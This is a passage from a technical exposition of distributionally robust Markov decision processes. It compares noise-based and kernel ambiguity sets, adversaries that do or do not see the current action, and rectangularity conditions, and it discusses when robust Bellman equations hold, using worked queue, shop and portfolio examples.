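A Wasserstein ball of the same radius around the law of the next wait has no such limit. The adversary can move 0.05 of the probability from a 3-minute wait to a 13-minute wait, which also raises the mean to 2 minutes. If the workshop paid a penalty of 100 whenever a job waited more than 10 minutes, this adversary could move about 0.07 of the probability just past 10 minutes, causing an expected penalty of about 7 on the next job. The manager would then pay for faster service to avoid a penalty that the next job cannot incur.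 A modeller could exclude waits above 5 minutes from the kernel set, but working out that limit for each state and action requires $f$.

Wang and colleagues' portfolio model has similar constraints. Let $X_{t,i}$ be the dollar value of asset $i$, $A_{t,i}$ the amount bought (or sold, if negative), and $R_{t,i}$ the factor by which the asset's value changes. The next value is

$$X_{t+1,i} = R_{t,i}\,(X_{t,i} + A_{t,i}).$$

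The investor spends the money left from sales after purchases, and the reward is the utility of that spending. An investor with 60 dollars in shares and 40 in cash who spends all the cash has a cash balance of 0 next period, whatever the returns. A Wasserstein ball around the transition law could include distributions in which the cash account is 5 dollars in debt, which no return can produce.

With KL and $f_k$ balls, by contrast, absolute continuity prevents the adversary from creating a 13-minute wait, whether the ball surrounds the transition law or the noise. The two positions give the same worst case if the adversary may choose a new law for each state and action and the noise affects the reward only through the next state. For example, raising the probability of a 3-minute wait from 0.5 to 0.6 means raising the probability of a 2-minute gap by the same amount, and the divergence is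 the same for both changes. If several gaps lead to the same wait, the adversary multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, and the divergence is again the same.

The positions still differ for divergence balls when the same noise law applies to several states or actions. If the probability of a 2-minute gap is 0.6, it stays the same at every queue length, whereas an adversary who chooses each transition law separately could make short gaps likely in some states and rare in others. Li and Shapiro show that if every combination of state, action and noise leads to a different next state, the transition probabilities at one state and action determine the noise law, and therefore the probabilities at every other state and action. The set of kernels then fails the rectangularity condition unless the noise set contains only one law. Wang and colleagues restore some of the adversary's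 freedom by allowing a new noise law at every step. Whether that law may also depend on the action is a separate modelling choice. They think it should in the portfolio, where the market may react to trades, but not in the queue.

### What one observation teaches

The main reason to prefer the noise formulation is that it needs less data. When the manager records a gap of 2 minutes, she can compute what the next wait would have been, $(x + 1/a - 2)^+$, for every waiting time $x$ and service rate $a$. Wang and colleagues call this simultaneous learning across all states. A manager who doesn't know $f$ learns only that a job with a 3-minute wait and a rate of 0.5 was followed by another 3-minute wait.

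Suppose the manager divides waiting times into 50 intervals and considers 10 service rates, which makes 500 pairs. A record of 100 gaps provides 100 draws of the next wait for each pair. Without $f$, the same number of draws would take 50,000 transitions, spread evenly over the pairs. If she doesn't divide the waiting times into intervals, the same wait may never occur twice, so she needs some assumption that links nearby states to learn about most of them from the data.

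Wan and colleagues measure the advantage for ordinary, non-robust learning in finite problems. They use regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with the best policy. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they compare three cases:

| What the learner knows | Regret |
|---|---|
| Neither $f$ nor the noise | at least $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}$ |
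| $f$, but the noise is hidden | $H r\sqrt{K}$ |
| $f$ and the observed noise | $H\sqrt{rK}$ |

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $r$ measures the complexity of the noise and is at most the number of values the noise can take. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and $r = 10$, the factors that multiply $H\sqrt{K}$ are 100, 10 and about 3.2. Since the average regret per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, a learner with neither $f$ nor the noise needs roughly a thousand times as many episodes to reach the same average as one with both.

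We can also use old records to test new policies. For example, a retailer can run last year's demand through $f$ under an ordering rule that nobody used last year. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) lists this among the benefits of the formulation. Such tests work only if the policy doesn't influence the noise. Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, make this a basic assumption and find it reasonable for inventory, where demand doesn't depend on the stock level or the order. It fails in a queue if customers see a long line and go elsewhere, because the gaps between arrivals recorded under slow service are then a poor guide to arrivals under fast service.

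When states share data, they also share its errors. If the 100 recorded gaps happen to be unusually long, the manager underestimates waiting times in every state, so the ball around the recorded gaps is as necessary as before.

### When the noise is hidden

To use the data this way, the controller must observe $W$ or infer it. Sometimes the transition is enough. In the example, a next wait of 3 minutes implies a gap of exactly 2 minutes, but a next wait of zero implies only that the gap was at least 5 minutes. If the workshop records waiting times and not arrivals, it can't recover the exact lengths of those longer gaps.

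Inventory has the same problem. A shop that sells out of its last 20 units knows that demand was at least 20, but the sales record doesn't include the customers who left empty-handed. Wan and colleagues give this example and a similar one from ride-sharing, where users leave the platform when no driver is available. Their algorithm for hidden noise still learns, but its regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$. Where possible, it is better to record the noise itself. A workshop can log arrivals, and an investor can look up the returns of assets she doesn't own.

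### Is $f$ ever known?

An engineer might object that nobody knows $f$ exactly, and that assuming it is known removes the hard part of the problem. This objection is largely right for robots, whose friction and masses are uncertain.

In inventory, finance and queueing, however, $f$ is mostly bookkeeping. The new stock is the old stock minus demand plus newly arrived orders, and a portfolio's next value is the amount held times the return. These rules are known from the system's design, so they don't need to be estimated. Wan and colleagues list inventory control, portfolio optimisation and resource allocation as problems with known dynamics.

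The actual formulas are still simplifications. Wang and colleagues' portfolio has no transaction costs, and every job in their queue needs exactly one unit of work. The modeller can often repair this kind of error. A known brokerage fee belongs in $f$, and if jobs vary in size, the size $Z_n$ can become a second noise variable:

$$X_{n+1} = (X_n + Z_n/A_n - W_n)^+.$$

The drawback is that the workshop now has to record job sizes as well as arrivals, and the ball has to be centered on their joint distribution.

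If the mechanics are unknown, the controller can try to learn them too. For linear systems, Pan and Faulwasser (2023), in *Distributionally robust uncertainty quantification via data-driven stochastic optimal control*, use previously recorded data in place of the equations while keeping an ambiguity set for the noise. This approach relies heavily on linearity. *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) instead estimates the dynamics from recorded triples of state, input and next state, and uses a different ambiguity set for each state. This needs no formula for $f$, but each triple is again evidence about only one state and action, and extending it to others requires an assumption of smoothness.

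### What happens when $f$ is wrong

The robust floor now depends on $f$ as well as on the ball. An error in $f$ is harmless if some noise law in the ball has the same effect. Suppose service in the workshop really takes 2.2 minutes instead of 2. The next wait is then

$$(5.2 - W)^+ = (5 - (W - 0.2))^+,$$

so the real queue behaves like the modelled queue with gaps 0.2 minutes shorter. A Wasserstein ball with 0.2 minutes of radius to spare covers the error. At a slower rate, where the model puts service at 10 minutes, the same 10% error amounts to a full minute and needs five times as much spare radius. A KL ball around recorded gaps of 2 and 6 minutes can't cover even the smaller error, because it contains no law with gaps of 1.8 and 5.8 minutes.

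No change to the noise law can account for some other errors. Suppose the investor's broker charges a monthly fee of 5 dollars that the model omits. Her empty cash account then goes to −5, but $f$ gives 0 for every possible return. The kernel set does allow the transition to −5, which seemed absurd earlier but is what happens here.

More data about the noise don't correct errors in $f$. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) studies a related problem, in which $f$ is correct but the noise law changes after training. The loss splits into a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part that reflects the mismatch between the old and new laws. The loss from an error in $f$ resembles the second part, since it would remain even if the controller knew the noise law perfectly.

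The damage from a small error is limited if the value function isn't too steep. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, bound the loss from using a policy designed for the wrong model by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the true and assumed kernels. They study policies designed for a single model, but a similar argument works for the robust floor. Suppose $f$ misplaces the next state by at most $\varepsilon$, and moving the state by one unit changes the robust value by at most $L$. Each step then costs at most $\gamma L \varepsilon$, and over all steps the true return can fall below the promised floor by at most

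$$\frac{\gamma L \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is at most 10 in the queue, because an extra minute of waiting now adds at most one minute to every later wait. An error of 0.2 minutes in a fixed service time can therefore add up to 18 minutes of discounted waiting. The bound is exact when the server is never idle, since the delay then grows by 0.2 minutes with every job.

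A modeller who suspects an error in $f$ can still put a Wasserstein ball around the kernel. In the queue, if the noise law is off by at most $\delta$ and $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$, both in minutes, a radius of $\delta + \varepsilon$ covers both errors. According to *Bounding the difference between the values*, the gap between the robust value and the value under any one kernel in such a ball is at most proportional to the radius, so covering a small error in $f$ need not make the robust value much worse. If there are several candidate versions of $f$, the modeller could instead let the adversary mix them, an approach that Li and colleagues develop. The larger ball keeps the data advantage, because its centre still comes from $f$ and the recorded gaps, and each gap still counts for every state. But the adversary can again choose waits that the queue could never produce.

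## What changes when the adversary can see the current action?

At each step of a robust control problem, the controller chooses an action and the adversary chooses a probability law, and the order of these choices is part of the model. Wang and colleagues define two adversaries for the noise formulation. A current-action-aware adversary picks the law of the noise $W_t$ after seeing the past, the current state $x_t$ and the current action $a_t$. A current-action-unaware adversary sees all of this except $a_t$, so it must pick one law for $W_t$ that applies whatever action the controller takes.

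Whether the adversary sees the current action matters only when the controller randomises, because both adversaries, even the "unaware" one, know the controller's policy. If the policy is deterministic, the adversary can work out the action from the state. If the policy is to flip a coin, the unaware adversary knows the odds but doesn't see how the coin lands.

### The two Bellman equations

Let $\varphi(a)$ be the probability with which the controller takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the ambiguity set for the noise law. Against the aware adversary, the robust Bellman equation is

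$$u(x) = \sup_{\varphi} \sum_a \varphi(a) \inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \psi}\bigl[r(x,a,W) + \gamma\, u(f(x,a,W))\bigr].$$

Against the unaware adversary it is

$$\bar u(x) = \sup_{\varphi} \inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \varphi(a)\, \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \psi}\bigl[r(x,a,W) + \gamma\, \bar u(f(x,a,W))\bigr].$$

The two cases differ only in where the infimum is taken. For the aware adversary, it is inside the average over actions, so each action gets its own worst-case law, while for the unaware adversary it is outside, so a single law minimizes the whole average. The minimum of an average is never below the average of the separate minima, so $\bar u(x) \ge u(x)$ in every state.

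Against the aware adversary, each action ends up with a single number, its worst-case value. An average of these numbers can't exceed the largest of them, so the controller may as well take the action with the largest number every time:

$$u(x) = \sup_{a} \inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \psi}\bigl[r(x,a,W) + \gamma\, u(f(x,a,W))\bigr].$$

This shortcut fails against the unaware adversary, because the worst law depends on the mix of actions. Changing the mix can force the adversary to switch to a less harmful law.

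### The shop, solved twice

In the shop example, $W$ is today's demand, which is also the next state. The adversary picks the probability $q$ of high demand from the range 0.3 to 0.7.

The aware adversary sees the order before setting $q$. It sets $q = 0.3$ after a high order and $q = 0.7$ after a low one, so either order matches with probability 0.3. Every policy, random or not, therefore earns 0.3 a day on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward satisfies $V = 0.3 + 0.9V$, so $V = 3$.

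Now suppose the adversary is unaware and the shopkeeper orders high with probability $\varphi$. The chance of a match is

$$\varphi q + (1-\varphi)(1-q) = 0.5 + 2(\varphi - 0.5)(q - 0.5),$$

and its lowest value over the permitted range of $q$ is $0.5 - 0.4\,|\varphi - 0.5|$. A shopkeeper who always orders high gets 0.3, as before. One who orders high four days in five gets 0.38. A fair coin flip gets 0.5 whatever the adversary does, for a total of 5. No policy has a higher floor, because the adversary can set $q = 0.5$, which holds every policy to 0.5.

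Since every ordering rule is worth 5 under the nominal model, the coin flip's protection costs nothing in expected nominal reward.

The general result has the same form. In their paper on the foundations of the subject, Wang and colleagues prove that a controller facing an aware adversary loses nothing by using only deterministic policies. They also cite earlier work showing that, against an unaware adversary, the best deterministic policy can be strictly worse than the best randomised one. The two adversaries are equally strong against deterministic policies, so the gap between $u$ and $\bar u$ is exactly what the controller gains by randomising against the unaware adversary. In the shop example, this gain is 2.

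The floor of 0.5 is a guarantee about the average over coin flips, so it holds only before the coin lands. Once it lands on "high", the worst law for a high order still gives 0.3. A shopkeeper who wants a floor for the order actually placed has to plan against the aware adversary.

### SA-rectangular and S-rectangular sets

Papers that put the ambiguity around the transition kernel usually describe the two cases by the shape of the ambiguity set. The set is SA-rectangular if the adversary chooses the next-state law separately for each state-action pair, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that doesn't depend on its other choices. This is equivalent to choosing after seeing the action. The set is S-rectangular if the adversary chooses, separately for each state, a list of laws with one entry per action, from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$ that may constrain the entries jointly. The adversary must choose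 this list before it sees the action.

In the shop, let $q_H$ be the chance of high demand after a high order and $q_L$ the chance after a low order. The SA-rectangular set is the full square where both range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the order doesn't affect the distribution of demand, then $q_H = q_L$, and only the diagonal of the square remains. The most damaging point is the corner with $q_H = 0.3$ and $q_L = 0.7$, which is not on the diagonal.

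A common noise law always ties actions together in this way. Once the adversary picks a law $\psi$ in some state, the function $f$ determines the next-state law for every action there. The choice doesn't restrict the adversary in other states, because it picks a new noise law at each step after seeing the state. The resulting set of kernels is therefore S-rectangular, and usually not SA-rectangular. (Sets that also tie different states together are harder to handle, and in general they have no Bellman equation of this kind.)

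S-rectangularity is the more general condition, because every SA-rectangular set is also S-rectangular, with $\mathcal{P}_s$ a product of separate sets for each action. But if a modeller starts from a particular set of kernels and removes the constraints linking the actions, the set grows. The resulting SA-rectangular set gives the adversary more power and lowers the controller's guaranteed return.

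The second comparison holds only when both sets come from the same starting point. In each state, a popular S-rectangular set gives the adversary a total budget of deviation from the nominal laws to divide among the actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) sets this budget at $|A|\rho$, the number of actions times a radius. The adversary can use $\rho$ on each action, as it could with separate balls of radius $\rho$, or the whole budget on one action. At equal $\rho$, this S-rectangular set therefore contains the SA-rectangular one and has the lower floor.

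The table gives the shopkeeper's worst-case daily reward under three ambiguity sets. In the shared-budget column, $q_H$ and $q_L$ may differ from 0.5 by at most 0.2 in total.

| Policy | Separate law for each order | Shared budget of 0.2 | Common law for both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Order high with probability 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Fair coin | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

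A budget of 0.2 doesn't cover every common law, though, because raising both chances to 0.7 uses 0.4. A budget that large lets the adversary reach the damaging corner, reducing the coin flip to 0.3 and a fixed order to 0.1. A modeller who believes that demand doesn't depend on the order should use the common-law set itself, since a budget set big enough to contain it loses the advantage of randomising.

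### When both adversaries give the same floor

Seeing the action helps the adversary only if the worst distribution depends on the action. In the workshop queue with two possible gaps between arrivals, suppose the only uncertainty is how often the short gap occurs. At every service rate, a short gap makes the next wait at least as long as a long gap would, so the adversary makes short gaps as frequent as it can, whatever the rate. The worst-case value is therefore the same whether or not the adversary sees the rate. With many possible gaps, the two values may differ, because fast service empties the queue before the longer gaps end, and the adversary then does best to alter only the shorter ones.

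The floors can also be equal when different actions have different worst-case distributions, provided the controller can choose an intermediate action. Suppose the shop sells either 0 or 10 units a day and loses 1 for every unit by which its order misses demand. Always ordering 10 loses 7 a day on average in the worst case, and flipping a coin between 0 and 10 loses 5 on average. Ordering 5 units every day also loses 5, without randomizing.

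An adversary that sees the current action is no stronger than one that doesn't whenever the reward plus the discounted next value is concave in the action, meaning each extra unit ordered helps no more than the one before. For any fixed demand, ordering the average quantity then does at least as well, on average, as ordering a random quantity. The controller therefore never needs to randomise, and without randomisation, seeing the action gives the adversary no advantage.

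The condition holds more widely than the usual examples suggest. Li and colleagues illustrate the need for S-rectangular sets with an inventory model in which the next stock is $S_t + A_t - D_t$, with linear charges for purchases, leftover stock and unmet demand. If the shop can order any quantity, these charges make the reward concave, and each Bellman step preserves the concavity of the value function. An adversary that sees the current order may be unrealistic in that model, but it doesn't lower the value the shop can guarantee. The same is true of the portfolio, where the investor's utility is concave and next period's holdings are linear in the trades. Seeing the action can lower the guaranteed value when actions are indivisible, for example when stock comes by the pallet or each delivery has a fixed charge. The shop with two order sizes is such a case, as are the finite action sets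 that most learning papers assume.

### Which adversary to assume

Wang and colleagues use the aware adversary for the portfolio and the unaware one for the queue. Customers arrive without knowing the service rate the manager has just picked, and an adversary who could match arrivals to that rate might make the policy too cautious. They also cite evidence that arrivals at call centres and hospitals vary strongly with the hour and the day of the week. This variation is a reason to doubt the nominal law, but it doesn't depend on the manager's current decision.

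Wang and colleagues make the same argument about inventory. An SA-rectangular adversary could respond to a large order with low demand and to a small order with high demand, even though customers never see the order. Li and colleagues call this power excessive and the resulting model unrealistic.

The choice of adversary depends on what can respond to an action within the same step. Other traders may see a large sale and react before the price settles. The unaware adversary can represent customers who stay away tomorrow because of slow service today, since it sees all earlier actions. But if customers can look at the shelves before deciding whether to buy or wait for a markdown, demand can respond to today's order, and the shop needs the aware adversary after all.

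When it is unclear whether the adversary can see the current action, it is safer to assume an aware adversary, because its floor holds either way. A shopkeeper who counts on 0.5 a day from choosing orders by coin flip may get only 0.3 if demand responds to those orders. The aware model also produces a deterministic policy, which is easier to explain and check than a randomized one.

But the aware model rates every ordering rule in the shop at 3, so it gives the shopkeeper no reason to choose the coin over a fixed order. If she picks the fixed order and demand is in fact independent of it, she gives up 0.2 a day of guaranteed reward for no benefit. When the aware model leaves several policies tied, it makes sense to break the tie by comparing their unaware floors.

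Estimation error is a separate case, because errors in old data don't depend on the agent's current action. Ho and colleagues say that S-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies when the modeller estimates the set from data. A rough calculation shows one reason. Suppose a state has ten actions whose values are estimated from separate samples, each with an independent, normally distributed error. To cover all ten true values with 95% confidence, separate ranges must each extend about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate. A shared budget can instead limit the sum of the squared errors to about 18.3 squared standard errors, with the same confidence. The budget excludes the very unlikely cases in which all ten estimates are badly wrong together.

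If the ten actions have equal estimates and standard errors, a controller who mixes them evenly loses at most about 1.35 standard errors under the S-rectangular model, compared with 2.8 under separate ranges. A controller who always takes the same action can lose 4.3, because the adversary can use its whole budget on that action. Mixing therefore reduces the worst-case loss, but the benefit shrinks if one action is clearly better than the rest, since including the others lowers the average.

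### Computing an S-rectangular update

The aware adversary's Bellman equation separates into one small problem per action. The computer finds the worst-case value of each action, often by solving a dual problem with one unknown, and takes the largest. When the actions share a budget, it has to find the controller's probabilities and the laws for all the actions together. A general-purpose solver can do this, but Ho and colleagues estimate that updating all $S$ states with $A$ actions takes about $A^3S^3$ operations in practice, compared with about $AS^2$ for an ordinary Bellman update. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is a billion operations compared with 100,000.

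Their paper of February 2026 reduces the computation in three steps. First, if the ambiguity set is convex and closed, a minimax theorem lets the controller and the adversary swap order without changing the value. The adversary now commits to its laws and the controller responds with the best single action, so the adversary has to keep the expected value of every action low at once. Second, the algorithm guesses a value $\theta$ and finds, for each action, the smallest deviation from the nominal law that lowers the action's expected value to $\theta$ or less. This calculation, called a projection, involves only one action at a time. Third, the algorithm adds up the sizes of these deviations. If the sum is within the budget, the true value is at most $\theta$; otherwise it is higher. The algorithm approximates the true value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

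In the shop with a shared budget of 0.2, future values are the same in both states, so only the daily reward matters. Limiting both orders to a daily reward of 0.4375 uses 0.0625 for each, or 0.125 in total, which is within the budget. Limiting them to 0.375 uses 0.25, which exceeds it. The search narrows to 0.4, which uses exactly 0.2 and matches the floor for the coin flip in the table above.

The method's speed depends on how quickly it can compute each projection. Ho and colleagues derive fast routines for four sets: the weighted 1-norm (total variation, up to scale and weights), the weighted 2-norm, KL, and Burg entropy (reversed KL). They also measured how long it took to solve randomly generated problems with a discount factor of 0.99 on a single processor thread. The times below are for 90 states and 10 actions, and the complexities omit logarithmic factors that depend on the accuracy.

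| Budget measured by | Cost of one update of all states | Time, Ho and colleagues | Time, fastest commercial solver tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $AS^2 \log S$ | 19 s | 826 s |
| 2-norm | $AS^3$ | 115 s | 686 s |
| KL | $AS^2 \log A$ | 135 s | 9,177 s |
| Burg entropy | $AS^2 \log A$ | 47 s | 3,593 s |

The unaware adversary therefore adds only a logarithmic factor to the time an ordinary update takes for three of the four sets. The paper claims a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, which best fits single projections, where the speed-up reaches a factor of about 1,500. For complete solutions of the random problems, the speed-up over the fastest commercial solver ranges from a factor of about 5 to about 160. With 100 states and 100 actions under the 1-norm, for example, the solution time falls from 4.7 hours to 104 seconds.

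The comparison with earlier specialised software is less one-sided. An existing homotopy method for the 1-norm follows the solution as the budget grows from zero. It took 4,241 seconds on the largest random problem, about 40 times as long as the new algorithm, but it was faster on all 15 standard benchmark tasks. On the taxi task, in which a simulated taxi collects and delivers passengers on a grid, it took 31 seconds and the new algorithm took 560. The ranking may have reversed because actions in the taxi task have predictable results, while each action in the random problems can lead to 30% of the states. The new algorithm's main advantage is that it also handles the 2-norm, KL and Burg entropy, which the homotopy method doesn't.

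Learning also seems tractable when the adversary cannot see the current action. Li and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, although the controller must search among randomised policies.

The fast algorithms don't apply to a common noise law, because they need a budget that is a sum of separate costs, one for each action. Ho and colleagues mention sets built from shared underlying factors among those that their form can't express. But a common law is often easy to handle in another way. After the swap, the adversary chooses a single law $\psi$ to minimise the value of the best action:

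$$\min_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}} \max_a \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \psi}\bigl[r(x,a,W) + \gamma\, \bar u(f(x,a,W))\bigr].$$

If the noise takes $m$ values, this is a convex problem with $m$ unknown probabilities, however many states there are. In the shop example, the problem is to minimise the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, and the answer is 0.5.

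## When does a robust problem have a Bellman equation?

Each robust Bellman equation covers a single step, while the robust value is the best worst-case total over the whole future that the controller can secure with an allowed policy. Each equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason as the ordinary Bellman equation, but that solution may differ from the robust value. When the two agree for every starting state, the problem satisfies the dynamic programming principle.

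If the principle holds, a controller that has solved the equation needs no memory, because the rule that attains the maximum in a state remains the best rule on every later visit. Wang and colleagues prove that, in that case, a rule that falls short of the maximum by at most $\eta$ in every state loses at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a shortfall of at most 0.01 in every state, the total loss is at most 0.1. Nearly every robust learning algorithm works by estimating the equation's solution, so if the principle fails, an algorithm can converge to that solution and still not find the best policy.

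### Who remembers what

Wang and colleagues sort controllers and adversaries by their memory. A history-dependent player can use everything that has happened so far. A Markov player knows only the current state and the date, so its rule may change from day to day but can't react to past events. A time-homogeneous player uses the same rule for ever. (Whether the adversary sees the current action is a separate matter.)

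These three types give nine pairings of controller and adversary. Wang and colleagues examine all nine for four kinds of problem with finitely many states and actions, which makes 36 cases. In the table, a set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two laws in it.

| Controller's memory against adversary's | SA-rectangular set | Convex S-rectangular set, randomised controller | Non-convex S-rectangular set, randomised controller | S-rectangular set, deterministic controller |
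|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller has no more memory (6 pairings) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| History-dependent against Markov | yes | yes | yes | no |
| History-dependent against time-homogeneous | yes | yes | no | no |
| Markov against time-homogeneous | yes | yes | no | no |

"Yes" means that the Bellman equation gives the robust value in every problem of that kind. "No" means that Wang and colleagues found a counterexample, though the equation may still give the robust value in other problems of that kind.

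In all five failures, the controller's guarantee still holds, but some policy that uses memory or the time step could guarantee more. A memoryless policy that solves the Bellman equation earns at least its Bellman value against every adversary in the table, because the adversary has to pick from the same set at each step, however much it remembers.

### Why the equation usually holds

In the first row of the table, the controller has no informational advantage. If both players have the same kind of memory, the robust value equals the Bellman value. Giving the adversary more memory doesn't change this, because it can't raise the robust value and the memoryless policy still guarantees the Bellman value.

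A controller that randomises also gains nothing from full memory against a Markov adversary. The adversary can't see the past, but it knows the policy, so it can work out how often the controller will take each action in a given state on a given date, averaged over all possible histories. That average is itself a randomised action, so the controller could do just as well by randomising based only on the current state and date.

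The other reason is that the maximum and minimum in the equation can sometimes be swapped without changing the Bellman value, as in Ho and colleagues' algorithm. The adversary can then announce a law for each state in advance and never change it. The controller faces an ordinary MDP, where remembering the history doesn't help, so even a time-homogeneous adversary can prevent a history-dependent controller from getting more than the Bellman value.

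Sion's minimax theorem permits the swap if both players choose from convex sets, at least one of the sets is compact (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many states), and the expected value is linear in each player's choice. The set of randomised actions is convex and compact, so the ambiguity set only needs to be convex. Julien Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) point out that the theorem applies to the one-step problem in each state but not directly to the total return. The total contains products of transition probabilities from different steps, so it is neither convex nor concave in the adversary's choice.

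SA-rectangular sets don't need to be convex. The worst law for each action doesn't depend on the laws for the other actions, so the adversary can choose the worst law for every action before the controller moves.

Total variation, KL, $f_k$ and Wasserstein balls around a transition law are all convex, so the Bellman equation holds for most problems in the literature if the controller may randomise. Non-convex sets arise when a modeller takes the union of several balls, or believes that the system is deterministic but doesn't know which of several rules it follows. Wang and colleagues also found that robust learning papers commonly assume a time-homogeneous adversary but cite Iyengar's theorem, which concerns a Markov adversary. This mismatch doesn't matter for SA-rectangular sets, because the equation holds in all nine pairings.

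### A shopkeeper who keeps records

Suppose the adversary in the shop must permanently fix the chance of high demand at either 0.3 or 0.7. A rectangular adversary could pick one chance for days after high demand and another for days after low demand, which would give the shopkeeper two numbers to learn. This example uses one number to keep the arithmetic short. Solving the Bellman equation still gives the coin flip, with a value of 0.5 a day, or 5 in total.

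A shopkeeper who keeps records can do better. She orders whichever quantity would have matched demand more often so far, and flips a coin if there is a tie. After one day, her guess is right with probability 0.7, and her expected reward is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. It rises to about 0.63 after five days and 0.69 after nineteen. Her total is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(0.5 + \frac{0.08\,\gamma}{\sqrt{1-0.84\,\gamma^2}}\right),$$

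which is about 6.27 for a discount factor of 0.9. For 0.99 it averages 0.69 a day, and as the discount factor approaches 1 the average approaches 0.7.

Now suppose the adversary can fix any chance from 0.3 to 0.7. It picks 0.5, which makes the records useless to the controller. No policy can then guarantee more than 0.5 a day, so the Bellman equation is correct again. Its solution is the same for both sets because, for any fixed action probabilities, the expected value is linear in the adversary's law, so adding mixtures doesn't change the minimum. In effect, the equation always gives the answer for the convex version of the set, and a controller with memory can do better than that when the actual set lacks the mixtures.

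Relying on records is risky if the demand distribution can change. An adversary with a memory could set demand against the current majority every day. The record-keeper would then get only 0.3 on days without a tie, while flipping a coin would still give 0.5. The shopkeeper should rely on her records only if she has good reason to think demand has settled.

### Calendars instead of coins

When the adversary must keep the same law throughout, a controller that sees only the current state and the date can still learn which law it faces. In one of Wang and colleagues' counterexamples, the controller has two actions in some state, and the adversary has two laws. The first action always leaves the controller in that state under one law and always moves it elsewhere under the other. If the controller takes this action on day 0, it can tell from its state on day 1 which law the adversary chose.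 The Bellman value is 1, but a policy that uses the date guarantees 1.2.

The other three failures concern controllers that may not randomise. In the shop, a deterministic shopkeeper has a Bellman value of 0.3 a day, or 3 in total, even when the adversary may choose any chance from 0.3 to 0.7. If that chance is fixed for ever, she can order high one day and low the next. A chance $q$ then gives her $q$ and $1-q$ on alternate days, for a total of at least

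$$\frac{0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.89.$$

A history-dependent shopkeeper can use the same policy, so the equation fails for her as well.

Alternating doesn't work against a Markov adversary, which knows what she will order on each date. But she can base her orders on a past random event. For example, if a fair draw determined the shop's opening state, she can always order high after one outcome and always order low after the other. The adversary doesn't remember the draw, so every day it faces even odds of a high or low order, and she gets 0.5 a day on average.

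These cases matter where open randomisation is unacceptable. Wang and colleagues give the example of medicine, where assigning treatments at random may be illegal or unethical. But anyone who objects to random assignment would probably also object to a rule based on an irrelevant event in a patient's past.

### Learning a fixed law in general

The shopkeeper sees demand whatever she orders, so she can learn about it without changing her orders. In most problems, however, the controller learns about an action only by taking it. For a history-dependent controller facing a time-homogeneous adversary with a non-convex set, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that first explores and then exploits.

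During exploration, the controller takes random actions until it reaches the state it wants to study, then tries the chosen action and records the next state. It repeats this until it has $m$ samples for every state-action pair. It then treats the observed frequencies as the true transition law, solves the ordinary Bellman equation, and follows the resulting policy forever. This second phase includes no protection against an adversary, because the adversary has already made its only choice.

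The exploration lasts $n = 1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps. As the discount factor approaches 1, $n$ grows without limit, but its share of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ shrinks to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the average loss per step, compared with the best history-dependent policy, then also goes to zero. They assume that, under every kernel in the set, the controller can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. This rules out experiments with permanent consequences, such as driving a robot off a table.

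The theorem says little about realistic horizons. To get even one sample for each state and action, its formula needs

$$n \ge 8\,|S|\,|A|\,D^3\,|A|^D.$$

With the shop's two states, two actions and $D = 10/3$, that is about 12,000 days. The policy explores for that long only when the effective horizon is about 140 million days. But simple record-keeping already beat the Bellman value at an effective horizon of 10 days. The constants in the proof are very loose, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that learning can succeed than as an estimate of how long it takes.

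### Sets that tie states together

So far the adversary has been free to choose separately in each state. Suppose a trader sells umbrellas one day and ice cream the next. He earns 1 on an umbrella day if it rains, and 1 on an ice-cream day if it stays dry. The adversary chooses the chance of rain, between 0.3 and 0.7, but it must be the same every day.

A Bellman equation with a separate minimum for each state gives an expected reward of 0.3 every day, or 3 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. This would require rain to be rare on umbrella days and common on ice-cream days, but the chance of rain must be the same on both. If the trader starts with umbrellas, the worst chance of rain is 0.3 and his total is 4.89, like that of the shopkeeper who alternates her orders. If he starts with ice cream, the worst chance is 0.7. No single chance of rain is the worst for both starting states, so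 the adversary can't solve its problem one state at a time.

Rectangularity removes this conflict. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, a rectangular adversary solves its own MDP, where its actions are the permitted transition laws and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the worst kernel. Without rectangularity, even the best policy may depend on the distribution of starting states.

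Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets, so an efficient method for all such problems would also efficiently solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. According to Li and colleagues, the result holds even with finitely many states and an ambiguity set with flat sides.

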